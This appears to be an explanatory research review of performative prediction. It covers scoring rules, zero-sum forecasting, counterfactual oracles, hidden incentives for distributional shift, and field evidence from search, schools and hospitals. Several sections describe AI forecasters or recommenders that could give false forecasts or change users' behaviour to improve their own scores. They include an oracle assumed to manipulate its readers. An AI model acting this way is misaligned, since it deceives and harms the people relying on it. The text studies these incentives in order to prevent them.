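A model trained entirely on synthetic text need not collapse if the source of that text is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model collapses if data from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models, but not if it trains only on the output of a stable model.

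Even a good source can become outdated. Le created 2,000 fictional people, each living in a city, and trained OPT-125m on text that was 30% fresh. When each generation continued from the previous one's weights, the model gave the right city for 65% of people if nobody moved. If 40% of people moved between generations, it gave the right city for 28% and a former city for 21%. When all the text was fresh, it never gave a former city for more than 3% of people.

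The supply of fresh text may depend on the models, because people who ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves. Le models this choice mathematically, setting the value of a correct answer at 1 and the cost of finding it out at c. People ask the model if its accuracy is above 1 − c, and what they write repeats its answers, including the mistakes. Accuracy falls until asking is no better than finding out. If c is 0.3, the model ends up 70% accurate, and people are no better off than they were without it. If they can check an answer at a cost of 0.05, and find the right one themselves if it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has not tested these predictions on real users, and assumes that everyone faces the same costs. If costs differ, the people who find it hardest to learn things for themselves still gain from asking.

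## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

Retraining fits each new model to past outcomes, so it takes the influence of earlier predictions as given. A forecaster paid for accuracy can instead look for the prediction that would score best, counting its effect on the event. That forecaster may well be an AI system, since AI matched professionals in 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

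### Scoring rules

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward from the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster announces probability p for an event whose true chance is q, and the penalty is the squared error. On average, the penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

As with the biased coin, the first term comes from the event's uncertainty and the second from the difference between the announced probability p and the true probability q. If the announcement does not affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the second term, so the best report is p = q.

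A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Squared error is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both reward honesty only if forecasts don't influence the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

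### Accuracy pays for certainty

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast that a new company will survive its first year with probability p. Investors and customers act on the forecast, so the company's actual chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Announced p | Actual chance q | Uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Cost of inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
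| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance of survival it brings about. But the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest when the forecaster announces certain survival (p = 1), even though a fifth of such companies then fail. Compared with announcing 0.6, announcing 1 adds 0.04 to the expected error through inaccuracy but removes 0.08 by making the company's outcome more predictable. In the terms used for models, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

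Here the false forecast helps the company. If p were the probability of failure and the same formula applied, the best-scoring forecast would raise the chance of failure from 60% to 80%.

Switching to the logarithmic score reduces the problem. A forecaster who announces 1 now risks an infinite penalty, so the best report is about 0.82. The company then survives 71% of the time.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

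Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent if people's response to forecasts varies smoothly and nothing makes that response match the scoring rule exactly.

A small change to the newspaper's forecast shows why. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the actual chance to 0.605. The forecast is now off by 0.005, which adds 0.000025 to the expected squared error, but the event is also less uncertain, which reduces that error by about 0.001. For small changes, the gain from steering is roughly proportional to the change, while the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to the square of the change.

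Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how inaccurate the best report can be. Let α be the strength of the forecast's influence, so that changing the forecast by 0.1 changes the actual chance by at most 0.1α. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, the best report differs from the actual chance by at most α/2. If α is below 1, the best report also differs from the self-consistent forecast by at most α/(2(1 − α)).

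With α = 0.5, the best report can be at most 0.25 from the actual chance and 0.5 from the self-consistent forecast. The newspaper's best report is 0.2 from the actual chance and 0.4 from the self-consistent forecast. If the chance of survival were 0.26 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.52, just above even odds, but the best report would still be 1. With α = 0.1, the best report can be at most 0.05 from the actual chance.

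Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated linear responses for events with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the actual probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers, and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. These figures depend on how the researchers generated the responses, so they don't estimate the error in real forecasts.

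### Changing the penalties

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close to self-consistent as one likes. The rule has to penalize small errors enough to outweigh the gain from steering the outcome. In the newspaper example, a rule whose penalty for a small error grows as e^(50p) makes 0.62 the best report, and the company then survives 61% of the time.

However, this rule penalises a small error about 4,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee penalises errors this unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that an AI model trained with such a rule might predict poorly wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given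 strength.

Boeken and colleagues take the reward for certainty out of the score. They estimate the event's uncertainty from repeated outcomes and subtract it, leaving an estimate of (p − q)². If n similar companies receive the same forecast p and a share s of them survive, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the newspaper announces 1 for ten companies and eight survive. The penalty is 0.04 − 0.018 = 0.022. Averaged over many such groups, the penalty is 0.04 for announcing 1 and zero for announcing 0.6, so the honest forecast receives the lower penalty.

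This method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if made. Under the corrected score, all three have an expected penalty of zero.

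### Competing forecasters

Competition between forecasters can remove the reward for certainty even when the outcome happens only once. Suppose the newspaper publishes two forecasts, the company's chance of survival depends on their average, and each forecaster earns the other's squared error minus their own. The uncertainty of the outcome adds the same amount to both expected squared errors, so it cancels out. Each forecaster's best report is then 0.6, whatever the other announces. If the other announces 1, reporting 0.6 makes the actual chance 0.7. The forecast of 0.6 is off by 0.1 and the forecast of 1 is off by 0.3, so the forecaster who reported 0.6 has an expected gain of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, whereas copying the other forecast would earn nothing.

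*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) develops this idea for decisions. Suppose a hospital asks how likely patients are to recover under each of two treatments, then gives the one with the higher forecast. If the forecasts affect patients only through the choice of treatment, they can't change the chance of recovery under a given treatment. Forecasts of what would happen if someone took a particular action are called conditional forecasts.

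When forecasts guide decisions, rewarding forecasters for accuracy creates a new incentive to lie, as an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm shows. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B leads the hospital to choose B and has a lower expected error of 0.19. Half as many patients recover, and because nobody receives A, the hospital has no data showing that the forecast for A was false.

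Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, pays each one the other's error minus their own, and uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If both report 20% for A, they both earn zero. If one switches to the true 50%, the hospital chooses A, and the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.25 against the other's 0.34, so the honest forecaster earns 0.09 on average. Exaggeration doesn't pay either, because if one forecaster's inflated figure leads the hospital to choose B, the other can profit by reporting 25%.

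Hudson proves a general version for two or more forecasters, each of whom earns their own score minus the average of the others' scores. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster can earn more by changing only their own, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that don't favor any particular action, outcome or forecaster, only zero-sum rules like this one can guarantee this result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

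The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so it does not cover forecasters with different information. Such differences are often the reason for asking more than one forecaster. Forecasts for actions not taken may also remain somewhat wrong unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses those actions at random. The actions also have to be specific. If a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, the forecasts can still influence the choice of meal.

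The method also needs forecasters who are good at conditional questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still considered AI systems worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions.

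Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training included the effect of the forecasts on the decision-maker's choice, so it directly rewarded manipulation. The resulting models became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

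Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked best when Hudson scored two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other. This version reduced manipulation faster and further than training the model with no reward for influencing the choice.

### When training exposes the incentive

These results assume a forecaster that chooses the forecast with the highest expected score, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if repeated retraining converges, it leads to a self-consistent forecast, because the forecaster never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause.

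*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which training methods lead a model to make, in effect, this kind of comparison. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. It calls an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the model would not learn to exploit it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

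One of their tests asks a model to predict two random numbers, both zero on average. If its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number has no noise in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 therefore raises the squared error now and lowers it later. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted close to zero, as intended. Population-based training trains many copies of a model at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models trained this way often predicted above 0.5, because copies that had made their own data easier to predict scored better and so spread. The problem was worse with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

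In another test, cooperating lowers a model's reward by 0.5 now but raises it by 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the model to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. With plain training, the model passed this test as well, but adding population-based training or another outer layer of optimisation often led it to cooperate.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action, failed in three of five runs without any outer layer. The model usually repeated its last action, so most of the times it cooperated came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimates therefore wrongly attributed the benefit of the previous action to the current one.

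Krueger and colleagues reduced these failures by rotating the models through separate copies of the environment, so that a model that makes the next round easier helps whichever model arrives next. In most cases, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under plain training. With ten models and replacement after every step, however, the models still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

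Rotation did not work well in a simulation of news recommendations, where people became more interested in topics they saw and used the service less if its top articles did not interest them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared models of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused larger shifts only above 60% accuracy.

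### Selected and accidental steering

Steering in the news simulation could be accidental or selected for by training. Even a recommender trained by plain gradient descent changed its users, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. This was accidental in that the recommender had not learned to cause the change to improve its later accuracy. Population-based training selected for the change by replacing other recommenders with those whose users had become easier to predict.

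Researchers can test whether steering is accidental or the result of selection by changing who benefits from it. The amount of steering alone does not distinguish the two. If a model steers less when another model gets the benefit, as in the rotation experiments, selection was probably responsible. Accidental steering would continue, and a company has to limit the effect itself to prevent it. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing a model's incentive to change people's preferences does not stop it from changing them incidentally.

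Selection can also happen outside the training program. Suppose a company trains twenty recommenders by plain gradient descent, gives each its own users for a month, and keeps the one with the most accurate predictions. Like population-based training, this favours recommenders that made their users predictable. Hudson lists two other ways a model might come to steer events. It might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy and then pursue that aim by influencing events once it can.

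### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast cannot influence people who never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is highly capable and would manipulate its readers if this increased its reward.

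In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases, people read the answer but the oracle gets zero reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

The drawback is that the oracle's answer is what Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction, and publishing it can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. As training continued, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts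 but not for published ones.

The oracle also learns slowly. If the system hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scored examples. Hiding more would speed up learning but deprive people of more answers, and a hospital might be unwilling to withhold any warnings. People can ask only questions that the system can score automatically and reliably. If the oracle's answer is hidden, they also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's forecast.

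A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be exactly what people need from a warning. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody acted on the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of risks, which should ideally prevent what they predict. It proposes an oracle that makes predictions using a model of the world in which nobody reads its answers, so people can read every answer in reality. But if they do, no new data can show whether the model correctly predicts what happens without a forecast.

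## Measured effects in search, schools and hospitals

A firm can gain from steering people only to the extent that they respond to its actions. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed measuring this response by the firm's performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that the firm can cause through a given set of actions.

### How much a firm can move people

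Suppose a video platform has n users and can choose any action f from a set F, such as deploying one of several recommendation models. Write z(u) for the current data of user u, and z_f(u) for the data that user would produce if the platform took action f. Then performative power is

P = largest value, over actions f in F, of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over all users, E averages over chance, and dist measures how different two data points are.

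An investigator chooses the people, the data and the distance to suit the question. For example, an investigator studying a platform's power over viewers could let z(u) be the minutes each viewer spends on radical videos, while one studying its power over the people who make videos could use the length and subject of what they upload. The investigator doesn't have to know how the platform makes decisions or define its market, a step that often causes trouble in antitrust cases. Because P is the largest effect of any action, measuring the effect of one action gives a lower bound on P.

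A firm with little performative power gains little from steering. Suppose the firm fits a model S to data from any earlier model, and O is the optimal model. Each action moves people's data by at most P on average, so the data from any two models differ by at most 2P. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, then

PR(S) ≤ PR(O) + 4LP.

S's loss on its own data is at most 2LP higher than on its training data. On the training data, S does at least as well as O, whose loss there is at most 2LP higher than on O's own data. With each model on its own data, S's loss is therefore at most 4LP higher than O's. For squared error on a yes-or-no outcome, L is at most 1, so a firm that can change the outcome for only one person in a hundred can lower its loss by at most 0.04 through steering.

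### Personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues used strategic classification to study what gives a firm this power. In the earlier loan example, applicants' scores run evenly from 500 to 700, and each applicant will raise their score by up to 50 points to get a loan. A single cutoff makes at most a quarter of them move, by 25 points on average, so the average change across all applicants is at most 6.25 points. If the lender could set each applicant's cutoff 50 points above their original score, everyone would move 50 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation maximises performative power in this model.

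Applicants have less reason to make an effort when they have alternatives. If they could get a loan worth 0.6 elsewhere without any effort, a loan worth 1 would justify only 0.4 worth of effort, or 20 points.

Competition can reduce performative power to zero. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and applicants choose the one with the lower cutoff. In equilibrium, each lender has lowered its cutoff as far as it can without losing money. If one raised its cutoff, its applicants would go to the other lender and their scores would stay the same. The result requires that applicants switch freely and that neither lender is willing to lose money. The two lenders could still change applicants' scores by raising their cutoffs together.

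The number of firms also affects which model they choose. In the biased-coin example, the optimal model for a single forecaster is θ = 1/3, while the stable model is θ = 0.25. If several forecasters each serve an equal share of the population, and each one's loss depends on everyone's data, the equilibrium is 0.286 with two forecasters and 0.256 with ten. Hardt and colleagues prove that such equilibria approach a stable model as the number of firms grows, because each firm has less influence on the data. Firms that colluded would choose the optimal model.

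### Rearranging search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and displayed its own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such changes in placement affect clicks.

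The researchers wrote a browser extension and recruited 85 volunteers through personal contact or email. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google, the extension randomly chose either the original page or one of six altered versions, and made any changes before the page appeared. It could reorder or hide items but not add any. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, about 99% of them on Google and the rest on Bing. The researchers discarded clicks from each volunteer's first four days, when people might have been more conscious of taking part, and from pages the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks.

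| Change to the page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | First result's share falls from 43% to 24% |
| First and third results swapped | First result's share falls from 43% to about 16% |
| Second and third results swapped | Second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| Shopping box shown instead of hidden | First result loses 23% of its clicks |
| Ads and shopping box shown instead of hidden | First result loses 44% of its clicks |
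| Ads and box shown, and first result moved to second place | First result loses 66% of its clicks |

The last three rows come from searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. Those searches produced only 3.2% of the clicks, or about 1,500, so the estimates are less certain than those for simple swaps.

If z(u) records whether someone clicks on the result that Google ranks first, the swap with the third result shows that Google's performative power is at least 0.27. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimated how much traffic a rival shopping site might lose if Google demoted it. They assumed that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, that 70% of those visits happen while the site is among the top two results, and that the demotion removes 53% of these clicks. Under these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

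In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. Raw clicks would therefore support whatever order a search engine trained on them was already using, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings they tested as close to stable. But clicks also depended on the result itself. Google's usual first result attracted more clicks at the top than the usual second or third result did when moved there. This difference is a stable signal of the kind that Hardt's analysis of retraining requires, but it would not be visible in a log of a single arrangement.

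The volunteers were not a representative sample of the public, although the Commission reported a similar loss of clicks for a two-place demotion in the UK. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. If Google permanently made its rankings worse, people might start looking further down the page or switch to another search engine.

### What the search experiment implies about sensitivity

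Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move per unit of change in a model's parameters. If we record each click as 1 when it goes to the usual first result and 0 otherwise, swapping the top two results moves the data by 0.19. A tiny change in the parameters can cause this swap when the two results have nearly equal scores. ε for that search is at least 19 if a change of 0.01 is enough, and at least 190 if 0.001 is enough. A single search may therefore have no finite ε.

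Across all searches, ε could still be small. Suppose changing a parameter by 0.01 swaps the top two results in only 1% of searches. The data then move by 0.0019 on average, or 0.19 per unit of change. Estimating ε requires knowing how many searches each parameter change affects. The search engine's owner could calculate this, but someone with only the volunteers' clicks could not.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites the experiment as an example of an outcome that jumps, and calls the usual assumptions of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice". The experiment supports a jump for individual searches, but whether the whole distribution of clicks jumps depends on how many searches change order at once.

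### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The same paper cites a study of Wisconsin schools as an example of a jump in education, but the evidence there is much weaker. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System. At the start of each school year, it used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label is supposed to be self-negating, because its purpose is to get the student help.

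*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 students who had received risk scores in eighth grade. Of those labelled low risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that an early study of the system had estimated.

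Successful help for high-risk students would lower the AUC, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the label raised every labeled student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the AUC would fall by only about 0.02, based on a rough calculation from the three risk groups.

The scores also greatly underestimated students' chances of graduating. For example, 80% of white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated. Non-white students with the same graduation rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have favoured white students over non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

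### Students on either side of the cutoff

To test whether the labels changed anything, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below and just above each cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. The system labelled students high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 0.755, and moderate risk if it was just above. The researchers included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

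| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The original 215,000 students help little because so few were close to a cutoff. A study would need roughly four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

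Perdomo and colleagues also looked for influence by adding the old scores to a model that predicts graduation, as in the method for learning from past predictions, but this test was inconclusive too. The Wisconsin results are therefore compatible with a jump at the cutoff but do not establish one.

How schools responded to the labels is also unclear. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded the help students received. Schools may have ignored the labels or offered help that didn't work. A counsellor who looked at the numerical scores would also have treated a student at 0.75 much like one at 0.76, so any benefit to both would not appear in the comparison.

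Trials of similar systems elsewhere give little reason to expect a large effect. In one trial described by Perdomo and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Individual scores or school-level information

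Schools might be able to choose whom to help without predicting each student's future. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available features and another only on information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. For each model, they then looked at the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. In the full model's group, 61% of students graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

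Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter if help raises each student's chance of graduating by the same fixed amount. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so each model would select about 7,150 of them. If help adds 5 percentage points, using either model leads to about 360 more graduates.

The argument depends on how the help works. Suppose instead that it prevents one in eight dropouts in the chosen group. The full model's group contains about 2,790 future dropouts and the school-level group about 2,290, so the help would produce about 350 extra graduates in the first group and 290 in the second. Targeting students by individual scores would then be about a fifth more effective. However, students in the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they might respond better to help.

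A school-level rule misses struggling students in successful schools, but it requires less data and can direct money to things that benefit a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

### A cutoff that doctors act on

A cutoff can have a clear effect when professionals have specific instructions for what to do on one side of it. In the United States, guidelines recommend intensive care for all babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth. Chyn, Gold and Hastings (2019), in *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children*, compared babies just below and just above this weight. Their sample was 2,726 children born in Rhode Island weighing between 1,300 and 1,700 grams. They left out births within three grams of the cutoff, where rounding could distort the comparison.

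Babies just under the birth-weight cutoff spent 3.4 more days in intensive care than babies just above it. Years later, their school test scores were 0.34 standard deviations higher, and they were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college. Chyn and colleagues found no sign that their parents had chosen better schools or that their mothers had worked different hours, so the early care may explain much of the benefit. The sample is small for such long-term outcomes, and some estimates lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the range of birth weights they included.

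The birth-weight rule is fixed and involves no learned model, but it can mislead anyone who trains one on these records. A flexible model could predict that a baby of 1,490 grams is likely to do better at school than one of 1,510 grams. That prediction is correct as long as the lighter baby gets extra care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs extra care could withdraw that care from the babies who were benefiting from it.

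*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* also cites the birth-weight study, which is better evidence of a jump than the Wisconsin study. This is because doctors had a standard response to the 1,500-gram cutoff, while schools had to decide for themselves what to do about a high-risk label. The difference isn't due to a much larger sample.

### Risk models in hospitals

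As with the readmission models, clinicians can lower a model's measured accuracy by preventing the events it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines this in a simulation based on a published model of health records. The simulation assigns treatment to some of the flagged patients who had not received it, then removes some of the bad outcomes among those newly treated. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell substantially, even though the model had not changed.

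Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others would deteriorate, so the model's AUC would be 0.72. If clinicians treat 40% of the flagged patients and the treatment works half the time, they prevent 10 cases and the AUC falls to 0.69. If they treat every flagged patient and the treatment always works, they prevent 50 cases and the AUC falls to 0.45. The model then looks worse than guessing, because all the patients who deteriorate are ones it did not flag.

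A model's AUC can also fall when nobody acts on its predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, researchers used live hospital data to run 12 models that predict laboratory results, without showing the predictions to clinicians. In this silent trial, the AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. Possible reasons include drift and data that the research database had but the live system lacked.

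If a model's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a hospital could not tell from those numbers alone whether clinicians were preventing harm or the live data were worse. A silent trial would give it a fairer baseline, because the move to live data could not explain any further fall after clinicians started seeing the predictions. Drift still could, so to rule it out the hospital could run the kind of randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer, and keep the model running silently for the clinicians who don't see its predictions.

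Simulations of retraining often leave out the model's influence on the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replays six years of emergency-department records. A model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the following six years. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining it every three months gave 0.892. The gain suggests that retraining helps with ordinary drift, but the replayed records contain no reactions to the retrained models.

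The original model's AUC, which measures only how well it ranks patients, was higher in those six years than in its training data, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds would be needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of this score. Its developers had to consider that doctors could already see the third version and might be acting on it. If they were, some patients would look low-risk in the records only because of the care that the old score prompted. The birth-weight records have the same problem, which the replay leaves out.

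None of these hospital studies compares a model's accuracy before and after clinicians began to act on it. They show how influence could distort accuracy and how large some other sources of error are, but they don't measure how much influence real hospital models have.

### Comparing the measurements

| Case | Measured effect | Direction | What made it visible | Time until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
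| First search result moved down one place | 19 points fewer clicks | Self-fulfilling | Random changes to each page | Seconds |
| High-risk label instead of moderate | 4.8 points more graduates, possibly zero | Self-negating, if real | Cutoff in the scores | About four years |
| Birth weight just under 1,500 grams | 17.1 points more college enrolment | Self-negating | Cutoff in a medical rule | About two decades |

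The direction of the effect depends on what people do with a prediction. A search engine promotes the results it rates highly, while schools and hospitals try to help the people they rate as at risk.

The effects also reach different shares of the population. Swapping the top two results on every page would move 19 of every 100 clicks away from the usual first result. Only 11% of Wisconsin students get a high-risk label, so even if the label raised graduation rates by 4.8 percentage points for all of them, the state would gain about one graduate for every 200 students. Although an extra graduate matters more than a redirected click, the search engine has far more performative power.

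Outsiders could run the search experiment without Google's cooperation because a browser extension can change a page on the user's own computer. Researchers could not change a school's risk labels or a hospital's treatment decisions this way, so they needed a cutoff and access to official records, and they learned only about people close to the cutoff. A recommender's owner can run a much larger test, as the short-video platform did with its bedtime campaign.

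A model's influence on outcomes is harder to notice and correct when those outcomes take years to observe. Wisconsin's eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because younger students had not yet reached graduation. If schools had found a better way to help high-risk students in the 2016–17 class, the training data would not yet have included those students.
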